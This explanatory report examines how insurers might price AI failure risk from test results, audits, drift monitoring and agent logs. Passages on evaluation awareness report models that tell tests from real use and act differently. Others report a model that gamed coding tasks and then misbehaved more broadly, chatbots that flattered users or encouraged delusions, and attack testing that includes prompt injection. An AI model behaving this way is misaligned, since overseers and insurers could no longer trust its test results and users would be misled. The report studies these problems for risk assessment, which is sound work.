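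The bounds assume that the tests are independent of one another. Test writers often break this assumption by rewording the same question many times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If the 3,000 questions were 120 questions in 25 versions each, and results for versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 880 independent tests. The bound would rise to about 1 in 290.

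Published test results are often hard to use for pricing. Anthropic reported that an early model, Claude 2, gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Kaur points out that this makes it impossible to calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that users experience and an insurer would need. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

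Public test sets don't help much either. Kaur compared two popular ones with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. Unless there is reason to think the two kinds of question are alike, a clean result on one puts no limit on the failure rate for the other. These sets contain hostile requests by design, so they are of little use to an insurer that covers wrong answers about refunds. They are also small. The largest of the eight Kaur examined had 2,100 items, too few to show that the failure rate is below even 1 in 1,000.

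An insurer that wants to charge lower premiums for safer models needs even more tests. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the insurer needs about 3,700 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A discount based on a slightly better score on a few hundred questions would mostly reward luck.

### The limits on showing very low failure rates

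To support a failure rate of 1 in a million, the insurer needs about 3 million clean tests. For the refund chatbot, this would be a waste of money. If each test costs 10 cents, 30,000 clean tests cost $3,000 and reduce the bound on the expected loss from $50,000 to $5,000. Running 3 million would cost almost $300,000 more and reduce the bound to $50.

Very low failure rates matter when a single failure can be ruinous. Suppose a model is used a million times a year and every failure leads to a $50 million claim. After 3 million clean tests, the bound on the failure rate still allows one such claim a year. To lower the bound on the expected annual loss to $50,000, the insurer would need to show a failure rate of at most 1 in a billion, which takes 3 billion clean tests and costs $300 million.

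Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing one copy of software that only just met this standard would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

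They also considered whether engineers could infer the final program's reliability from how quickly it improved as they fixed its bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

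Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives an input in service and takes little time to test. Testers can run many years' worth of inputs through such a system in a short time. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They thought this was unlikely to help with flight control, where the software receives ten or more inputs a second. The approach suits language models better, because a provider can run thousands of copies at once and many deployers ask only a few thousand questions a day.

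For language models, grading is a bigger obstacle than time. Someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and for a legal memo that takes a lawyer. A second model can do the grading cheaply, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a run of 3 million tests produces about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. The second model may also be most likely to miss the kinds of mistakes the tested model makes. If so, a run with no detected errors is much weaker evidence of reliability than it would be with accurate grading.

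### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. An ordinary test records only whether the answer was harmful. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer. In most of their experiments, they used the probability that the model assigned to a specific harmful sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, which they could calculate without the model having to write it.

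They then looked at how the risk from the worst question rises with the number of questions. For example, the worst of 100 questions might have a 1-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 a 1-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be about −1.8 for the worst of 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. The full method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for record floods, gives some reason to expect such a pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

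The forecasts were informative but rough. When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

An insurer would care more about the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the questions than about the single worst question. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance too. Their forecasts from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. With an error of that size, an insurer could estimate a true expected loss of $50,000 as $2,500 or as $1 million. That range is too wide for setting a premium, but the forecasts could help an insurer decide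 which perils to exclude or cap.

The test also favored the method in some ways. The forecasts covered at most 500,000 questions, whereas models in public use process billions a day. The researchers drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, but real attackers change their questions when the first ones don't work.

Another approach is to make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered the internal activity of five open models so that they misbehaved more often, then corrected for the alteration. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, but the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling to produce matching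 results. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Angell and colleagues can make these estimates only with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. An insurer usually can't access a commercial model's weights, so the provider would have to run the test and the insurer would have to trust the result. The researchers also found that the estimates are very sensitive to wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had a 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one harmful question, but a 1.5-in-1,000 chance when the question was paraphrased. An insurer would therefore need estimates for many versions of each question. For hallucination, the failure most relevant to ordinary deployers, the researchers tested only 20 questions, all chosen to mislead the model.

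Three 2026 papers by other groups also address the problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* covers models that a company has trained further for its own purposes, which typically show no failures in 2,000 test runs. The method partly reverses the effect of the extra training until failures appear, then uses those results to estimate the failure rate of the real model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* offers more precise probabilities for individual events, which could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* presents a way to train models so that their extreme risks are easier to forecast. This could interest insurers, who can often accept a somewhat higher loss if they know how large it will be.

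### How Munich Re assesses a model

Munich Re's aiSure business insures models that already have a track record. According to its Frequently Asked Questions page, Munich Re first reviews how the developer built and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short in future.

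Prosiegel, who leads Munich Re's underwriting of AI risks in North America, describes these steps in more detail in *Insuring AI*, a presentation to American actuaries. The first step covers the business problem, the preparation of the data, the training, and the arrangements for monitoring and updating the model. The second covers stress tests, variation over time and between subsets of the data, and the outlook for the customer's business.

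An insurer that looks only at average accuracy would charge the same for a steady model as for one whose accuracy varies widely from month to month, even though the second can cost it much more. For example, suppose a company guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments each month, and the insurer pays $500 for each fraud missed beyond the allowed 5%. There are 10,000 fraudulent payments a month, and the detector has caught 96% on average. If its monthly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points, it will miss the target in about 9% of months, and the insurer can expect to pay about $1,600 a month. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the detector will miss the target in about 25% of months, and the insurer can expect to pay about $11,300 a month, about seven times as much.

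Prosiegel compares an AI model to a portfolio of insurance policies. Each prediction, like a policy, carries some chance of a loss, and the insurer covers errors beyond the expected number, much as a reinsurer covers claims beyond the expected total. The comparison works well for a fraud detector that makes thousands of small, checkable predictions a month, but less well for a model that makes a few large decisions, whose errors don't average out.

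The size of the loss is also easier to estimate here than in a lawsuit, because the contract can fix what the insurer pays for each error. Munich Re says the premium depends on how robust the model is, but *Insuring Generative AI* doesn't give a formula for calculating the premium from the model's robustness. The review of the developer's methods must also involve a lot of judgment, since nobody can calculate how much a badly run monitoring team adds to the expected loss.

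Munich Re proposes to turn the problem of insuring generative AI into one it already knows. The insurer and the customer agree on a task, a definition of failure and a threshold, and the policy pays for damage if the model falls short. Munich Re would treat privacy similarly, by simulating many attacks on the model and using the share that succeed to estimate how often losses will occur. But the expected loss also depends on how many attackers will try, which the success rate doesn't measure.

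For products built on someone else's foundation model, the policy may also allow Munich Re to pause the cover, change the threshold or raise the price if the underlying model gets significantly worse or Munich Re expects it to. These terms make the insurance much easier to offer, but a deployer could lose its cover just as its model starts to fail more often.

### Conformal prediction

Munich Re's page on its assessment process also refers to two research papers that its staff helped to write. The first, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), deals with models that predict a number, such as a battery's remaining health. It estimates the chance that the true value will be further from the prediction than the buyer can tolerate.

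It builds on a technique called conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to draw a range around each new prediction. The user chooses how often the range should contain the true value, and the technique works out how wide it must be. Singh and colleagues run this in reverse, starting with the width and working out the probability:

1. The buyer sets a tolerance, for example 10 points either side of the prediction.
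2. The insurer collects cases with known answers that the developer did not use to train the model, and records the model's error on each.
3. For a new input, the insurer finds the widest conformal range that fits inside the tolerance. If this is the range that should contain the true value 96% of the time, the estimated chance of failure is 4%.
4. The insurer repeats this for a sample of inputs and averages the results. It doesn't need to know the right answers for these inputs, so it can use recent ones from the buyer's business.

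If the tolerance is the same for every prediction and the mix of inputs hasn't changed, the procedure is little more than counting. If the model missed by more than 10 points in 40 of the insurer's 1,000 known cases, the estimated failure rate is 41/1,001, or about 4.1%. The added case stands for the next prediction. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,001 errors, and an error of more than 10 points would be among the 41 largest.

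The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how its errors are distributed, which makes it attractive for an opaque model. Singh and colleagues prove that the estimated failure rate is, on average, at least as high as the true one. A second version makes better use of scarce data, but for that version they prove only that the true rate is at most twice the average estimate.

Even if estimates are correct on average, the estimate from one set of 1,000 cases can be too low, and so can the estimate for one type of input. These errors matter less to an insurer than to a single buyer, because an insurer that assesses hundreds of models will overestimate the risk of some and underestimate the risk of others. But its errors won't cancel out if the customers who accept its quotes are mostly the ones whose risk it has underestimated.

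The proof also assumes that known and future cases come from the same source. Singh and colleagues relax this assumption slightly. If some kinds of input become more common, the insurer can give more weight to known cases of those kinds, as long as the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they could measure the true failure rate. They tried four kinds of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, repeating each test with 100 random splits of the data. The average estimate was conservative in every setting, and the version with the weaker guarantee was usually the most accurate. When they changed the mix of inputs substantially, the unweighted estimates became too optimistic. The weighted estimates stayed conservative on average but varied a lot, even though the researchers assumed they knew exactly how the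 mix had changed, which an insurer would have to estimate.

The follow-up, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), extends the method to models that sort things into categories and tests it on five collections of real images. No method was best on all five. The conformal method did well on the three collections with fewer categories, but on ImageNet, which has many more, it overestimated the failure rate too much to be accurate. The researchers conclude that its estimates were cautious on every collection, though for one they report this only for most of the models. They had to give up the mathematical guarantee because the original approach produced estimates that were far too high when applied to categories.

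Munich Re says its methods can price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time, and refers readers to these papers. The papers estimate failure rates but do not calculate premiums. They also deal with numbers and categories, where checking an answer is simple. For language models, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a similar guarantee. It predicts a minimum number of answers a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears, and the user can choose how often this prediction should hold, such as 90% of the time.

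### Audits and certificates

Some insurers look at a company's safeguards as well as its model. AIUC, the start-up that offers up to $50 million of cover, bases its insurance on AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy.

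AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, says these cover hallucinations, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The tests include thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. Schellman then audits the evidence that the company meets the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit happens once a year.

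Zeltser sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company being certified also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money if a certified agent causes claims. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers.

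An insurer also can't treat the share of attacks that an agent fails to resist as its failure rate. AIUC chooses its scenarios because they are difficult, so an agent that fails 2% of them may fail far less often with ordinary customers. Kaur shows that how much a clean result reveals depends on how well the attacks separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If a set of attacks breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, surviving it cuts the odds that an agent is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the attacks instead break 85% of safe agents, the odds fall by only a third. To know which case applies, testers have to try their attacks on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

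If a skilled attacker makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, those attempts also count as one test. Thousands of scenarios may therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would.

Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, says AIUC ties its prices to the audit results and updates them after the quarterly tests. These prices are accurate only if agents with better scores cause smaller losses. Armilla also assesses AI systems before insuring them, and it depends on the same link between its assessments and later claims.

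Insurers could check this by comparing claims from customers with high and low scores, but they would need many customers. If uncertified agents had 2 claims per 100 policy-years and certified ones had 1, insurers would need about 1,800 policy-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC launched publicly only in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so it has had little time to collect such data. Insurers have not published claims histories for the AI products that Leung and colleagues studied, so outsiders can't make the comparison for those products.

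If certified agents have fewer claims, this may be because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer could still give certified agents a discount, because it only needs the score to predict losses. But a deployer deciding whether to pay for an audit would want to know whether the audit itself would make its agent safer. Failures are much more common than claims, so the quickest way to test the score would be to see whether agents with better scores fail less often in daily use.

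## When test results do not predict losses

An insurer that bases a premium on test results assumes that customers will ask questions similar to those in the test, that the deployer will keep running the same model, and that the model will behave as it did while being tested. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the real failure rate can be far above 1 in 1,000 despite 3,000 clean results. Insurers have remedies, but most cost money or return part of the risk to the deployer.

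### New questions and new answers

Prosiegel distinguishes two ways a model's surroundings can change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. In concept drift, the right answer itself changes.

Suppose 95% of the questions to a refund chatbot concern simple returns, which it gets wrong 0.05% of the time, and 5% concern orders from abroad, which it gets wrong 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If the deployer starts advertising overseas and foreign orders grow to 30% of the questions, the rate rises to 0.64%, although the model hasn't changed. The insurer has already measured both failure rates, so to correct for this covariate shift it only needs to reweight them by the new mix of questions, much as Singh and colleagues did. Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate on questions that were missing from the test,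 such as those about a product launched in June.

Concept drift is harder to correct. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the chatbot, its answers about the refund period become wrong. If 3% of questions depend on that period, the failure rate rises by about three percentage points, which is 30 times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean tests. Reweighting the old results won't reveal the problem, because the answer key is out of date too. Someone has to correct it and run the test again.

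In this example the deployer caused the change, so the insurance policy can require a retest whenever the deployer changes its terms. The deployer may get less warning when a court or regulator changes the right answer. For medical, legal and other sensitive work, where a representative test set may be hard to assemble, Munich Re suggests continuous testing with human feedback. This can catch drift that a yearly test would miss, but some wrong answers will already have reached customers.

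Deployers have their own reason to watch for drift. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that conventional cyber, professional and liability policies often don't address losses from drift, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

### Silent updates

A provider can also change the model without changing its name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same items to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. Three of the services changed during the month:

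- Mistral moved the account to a new system, which showed up mainly as a renamed menu option. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale and stayed there.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on the six days when it reported a different cutoff date for its knowledge.
- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. Its share of zero scores rose to between 8% and 14%, depending on the setting, from no more than 2.5% on other days. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself gave any sign of a change.

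These questions had no agreed right answers, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots became less accurate. The study also used consumer apps, while businesses usually connect their products to a model through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in an API. The study compared results from August and October 2025 for the same ChatGPT-5 model name, using 14 scripted openings in which a simulated user slid into delusions or conspiracy theories. In August, harmful behaviors such as flattery and encouraging delusions outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. An insurer relying on the August results would have charged too much for this peril, and the next change could just as easily make it charge too little.

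A product can also behave differently from the API. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as it did through the API. An insurer should therefore test the whole product, with the settings the deployer's customers will get.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much a single setting can change a model's behavior. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, and the damage showed only at 90%. When reasoning was off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A deployer that switches reasoning off in March to save money could therefore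 make a test run in January with reasoning on worthless.

One remedy is to keep the model fixed. Some model names in an API include a date and refer to a single version, and the policy can require the deployer to use one of these names. But providers eventually retire old versions, and a deployer that stays on one misses any improvements in later ones.

The other remedy is to retest. Suppose the refund chatbot normally fails on 0.1% of questions, and the insurer runs 500 fresh questions a week and investigates if there are three or more failures. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the first test after the update has an 88% chance of triggering an investigation. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the tests trigger a needless investigation about once every 16 months. At 10 cents a question, the testing costs $2,600 a year. But if the failure rate only doubles, to 0.2%, the test triggers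 an investigation in 8% of weeks. To detect a doubling reliably, the insurer would need about 18,500 questions before the update and another 18,500 after it.

Waiting longer between tests can be expensive. In the earlier example, the model answers a million questions a year and one failure in 100 leads to a $5,000 claim. A failure rate of 0.1% then produces $12,500 of expected claims a quarter. If the rate rises to 1% the day after a quarterly test, the insurer can expect $125,000 of claims before the next one. If other policyholders run the same model, the update will have reached them too.

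Insurers also need to know how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan's method starts by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. It can then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. That is precise enough for traits such as how often a model follows harmful requests, but much too coarse for a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 questions.

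### Clauses for a worse foundation model

Munich Re's clauses let it pause the cover, move the guaranteed threshold or change the fee if a foundation model gets worse. The fraud detector from the previous section shows who bears the cost in each case. Its seller guarantees that it will catch 95% of fraudulent payments each month. It catches 96% on average, and the insurer expects to pay about $1,600 a month. If an update to the underlying model lowered the average to 95%, the detector would miss its target in half of all months, and the expected payment would rise to about $15,000 a month.

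If the insurer raises the fee, the seller pays roughly $13,400 a month more. If the insurer lowers the threshold to 94%, its expected payment returns to $1,600, but the seller has still promised its customers 95% and must cover the $13,400 difference itself. If the insurer pauses the policy, the seller bears the full $15,000, though it may save on the premium.

All three clauses shift the cost of the update back to the buyer. The insurer then covers only chance variation around a known average, such as an unusually bad month. This is like a health policy that the insurer could reprice as soon as the customer fell ill.

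Fairer clauses would keep the old terms in force for, say, 60 days after an update, giving the buyer time to switch models or renegotiate its own guarantees. The insurer would have to charge for those 60 days in advance. Buyers should also look closely at the word "expected" in the pause clause, since it could let the insurer suspend cover before anyone has measured a decline.

### Tuning to the test

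*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes a June 2026 report on how insurers should evaluate models, written by Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at Gallagher Re. Pocock warns that developers increasingly train models on material from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them. This raises scores without making the models more reliable. If a model fails 2% of new questions but has memorized the answers to half of a test, it will fail only 1% of the test, and an insurer that bases its price on that result will charge half of what it should.

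Gallagher Re also objects that top benchmark scores now cluster near the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. Insurers can't use such scores to separate good risks from bad ones. The clustering matters less than Gallagher Re implies, because a science test would be a poor guide to refund errors even if scores ranged from 40% to 95%. A 98% score on a test of the insured task itself would be useful, because an insurer can price a 2% error rate.

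Developers can also tune a model to a test without intending to cheat. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to game its coding tasks began to misbehave more widely. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The obvious defense is a secret test, with new questions drawn from the deployer's records and an answer key that only the insurer holds. The insurer needs fresh questions at each renewal, because it usually has to send the questions to the provider's servers to run the test, and a deployer that learns which ones its product failed can fix those failures and nothing else. It also needs someone to grade the answers. Thorough testing is also expensive for small policies. Gallagher Re puts the cost of running one broad index of ten tests on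 Claude Opus 4.6 at just under $5,000, which is trivial for a $50 million policy but five times the expected annual loss of the small deployer in the first example.

### Attackers

Tests on a random sample of customer questions can estimate how often ordinary customers will trigger a failure, but not how often attackers will, because attackers search for failures deliberately. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the refund chatbot promise money that the company doesn't owe. If ordinary customers ask a million questions a year, they will trigger about ten false promises. An attacker whose script tries 100,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then post it online. If 2,000 people copy it, the chatbot will make 2,000 more false promises, which is 200 times the usual number for a year. Courts might refuse to enforce many of them, but the company would still have to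 pay for lawyers.

Insurers can hire testers to attack a model before covering it. The result depends on the testers' skill, and real attackers may have better tools by the end of the policy year. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026. Tricking a chatbot is different from exploiting a software flaw, but test results for resistance to attack probably go out of date faster than those for accuracy on ordinary questions.

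A contract can limit the insurer's losses where tests can't predict them. For example, the insurer can treat all claims that arise from one trick as one event with one limit. It then still needs to estimate how many tricks people will find, but not how many people will copy each one. The deployer bears any losses above the limit.

### Models that recognize tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for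 transcripts of models working as agents.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters to an insurer only if the model then behaves differently. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, also treats recognizing a test and acting on it as separate.

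Test results can understate or overstate the risk. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that a model may try harder to pass a test, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. In the second case, the insurer would charge too much.

An insurer can't rely on a model's answers to show when it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. Each model's internal activity differed enough between test prompts and real ones to tell them apart, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had detected a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, more often during tests. They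 then resampled their main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, but a 7.0% gap remained between its behavior in tests and in normal use. The gap was 65.3% in a smaller replication with another model.

The effect on a premium could be modest or enormous. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test questions, mistakes 20% of customers' questions for tests, and fails half as often on questions it classifies as tests. Its failure rate with customers will be 1.5 times the rate measured in testing. If it instead recognizes 99% of test questions, never mistakes a customer's question for a test, and fails only on questions it classifies as real, its failure rate with customers will be 100 times the measured rate.

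The modest case seems more realistic for a refund chatbot, because most of these experiments concern harmful or disobedient behavior, and a model that gets a refund period wrong probably doesn't know it is wrong. The danger is greater for agents that can move money or delete files. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. An insurer could likewise refuse coverage, or exclude the actions it can't test.

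Testers can make tests harder for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having a different model write a new one for testers to grade. This suits chatbots, as long as the deployer can share its customers' conversations. An agent can't safely repeat a real bank transfer, so testers have to simulate one, and models recognized agent tests most easily in 2025. Testers with access to a model's weights can also suppress its recognition of tests directly, but Heidari and colleagues found that strong suppression can make a model return empty answers.

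### Results the insurer never sees

A deployer can test its own product many times and show the insurer only the best results. Suppose the product's true failure rate is 1%, and the deployer runs 20 separate tests of 1,000 questions each. It can expect about ten failures per test on average, but only four or five in the best of the 20. An insurer that sees only that test will charge less than half the right price. If it saw all 20, it would have about 200 failures in 20,000 questions, which is enough to estimate the failure rate very well.

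Private test results also cause adverse selection, because deployers know them when they decide how much cover to buy. If an insurer knows that a deployer has run tests but not shared the results, it can assume they are bad and charge more, which gives deployers with good results a reason to share them. But insurers usually don't know which tests have been run.

Disclosure rules help because, in many countries, a buyer that conceals a fact that would have changed the price can lose its cover. An insurer can therefore ask for every test of the product in the past year, including the number of questions and failures. But a buyer that never tests has nothing to disclose, and a strict rule may lead some to stop testing. The insurer can avoid this by running the test itself. On a panel reported by The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re asked whether underwriters should "plug into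 people's AI systems and stress-test them". CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to do the verification.

Providers can also be selective about which test results they publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard display that separates a developer's own results from outsiders' and shows how far their scores differ, but the display can't include unpublished tests. If deployers know no more about the foundation model than the insurer does, the provider's hidden results won't affect which deployers buy cover, as a deployer's own secrets could. Those hidden results can still make the price wrong for every policyholder that uses the model.

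### Models that outsiders cannot test

The main example in Gallagher Re's June report was Anthropic, which had released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Pocock: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock expects insurers without an independent evaluation to charge for uncertainty and to treat a provider's size and brand as signs of safety.

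This is too strong as a general rule, since a good claims record would do instead. Mythos is also an awkward example, because the UK AI Security Institute tested it despite the restriction, and few deployers could use a model available only to vetted partners. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the same cyberattack tests. For most insurers, the bigger concern is that criminals will use such models to attack their cyber policyholders, and testing the policyholders' own chatbots wouldn't reveal that risk.

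The argument is stronger for new models, which have no claims record. Providers' safeguards can also make even a public model hard to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included these answers in its scores. Including them is right for an insurer if the deployer's users will trigger the switch to the older model as often as the tests did, but a drug company's staff would probably trigger it much more often than a shop's customers.

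### Assessors inside the developers

A few outsiders now have much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

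An insurer can't yet calculate a premium from this kind of work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions outside testing by METR, and says that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", partly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An insurer might respond by lowering its limits for agents with access to computer systems, but the system card gives no failure rate for any insured task.

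The assessors could be more useful for checking the assumptions behind other people's tests. Someone with employee-like access may be able to find out whether the provider changed a model after testing it, left bad results out of its published scores, or saw signs that the model recognized the tests. Reliable answers would let insurers reduce their margin for uncertainty. Insurers would also need to know what the assessors were free to examine and report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to use outward signs to judge evaluators' access and independence, because their contracts are not public.

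Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses bank examiners' confidential ratings to help set the premiums banks pay. For insurers to price AI risk the same way, assessors would have to grade models on a common scale, share the grades with insurers and revise them whenever a provider changed its model.

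## Pricing from records of what the system does

An insurer cannot set a price from a model's grade alone, even a reliable one, because the same model can do harmless work for one customer and risky work for another. Many models now work as agents that open files, change databases and pay out money. An insurer that can read the log of these actions knows what the agent did and how much was at stake, even if nobody can explain why.

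### The unit of insurance

Suppose two companies each give the same agent 100,000 tasks a year, and it makes a mistake in one task in 1,000. At the first company, the agent reads files and answers employees' questions about them. Employees notice most of the mistakes, so only one in 100 leads to a loss, of $500. At the second company, the agent issues refunds, and each mistake costs $100. The expected annual loss is $500 at the first company and $10,000 at the second.

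An insurer that based its prices only on which model a company uses would have to quote both companies the same amount, about $5,250 before loadings. The first company would probably decline, because that is more than ten times its expected loss, and the insurer would be left covering only refund agents.

| Unit of insurance | What sets the price | What the price misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | The job the model does |
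| Product | The model with its instructions, tools and safeguards | How each customer uses it |
| Deployer | Revenue and industry | How much of the work the AI does |
| Task | The agent's actions and the money at stake | Little, but the insurer needs the logs |

Insurers usually estimate a customer's exposure from its size or revenue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls these measures crude, because a company that occasionally summarizes documents may have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. It recommends measuring use directly by counting requests to the model or tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. But counting tokens could make the price less accurate in this example, since reading a long file takes far more tokens than issuing a refund, which has the higher expected loss. It would work better to count tasks by type and charge,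 before loadings, half a cent for each question about a file and 10 cents for each refund.

### From a log to a premium

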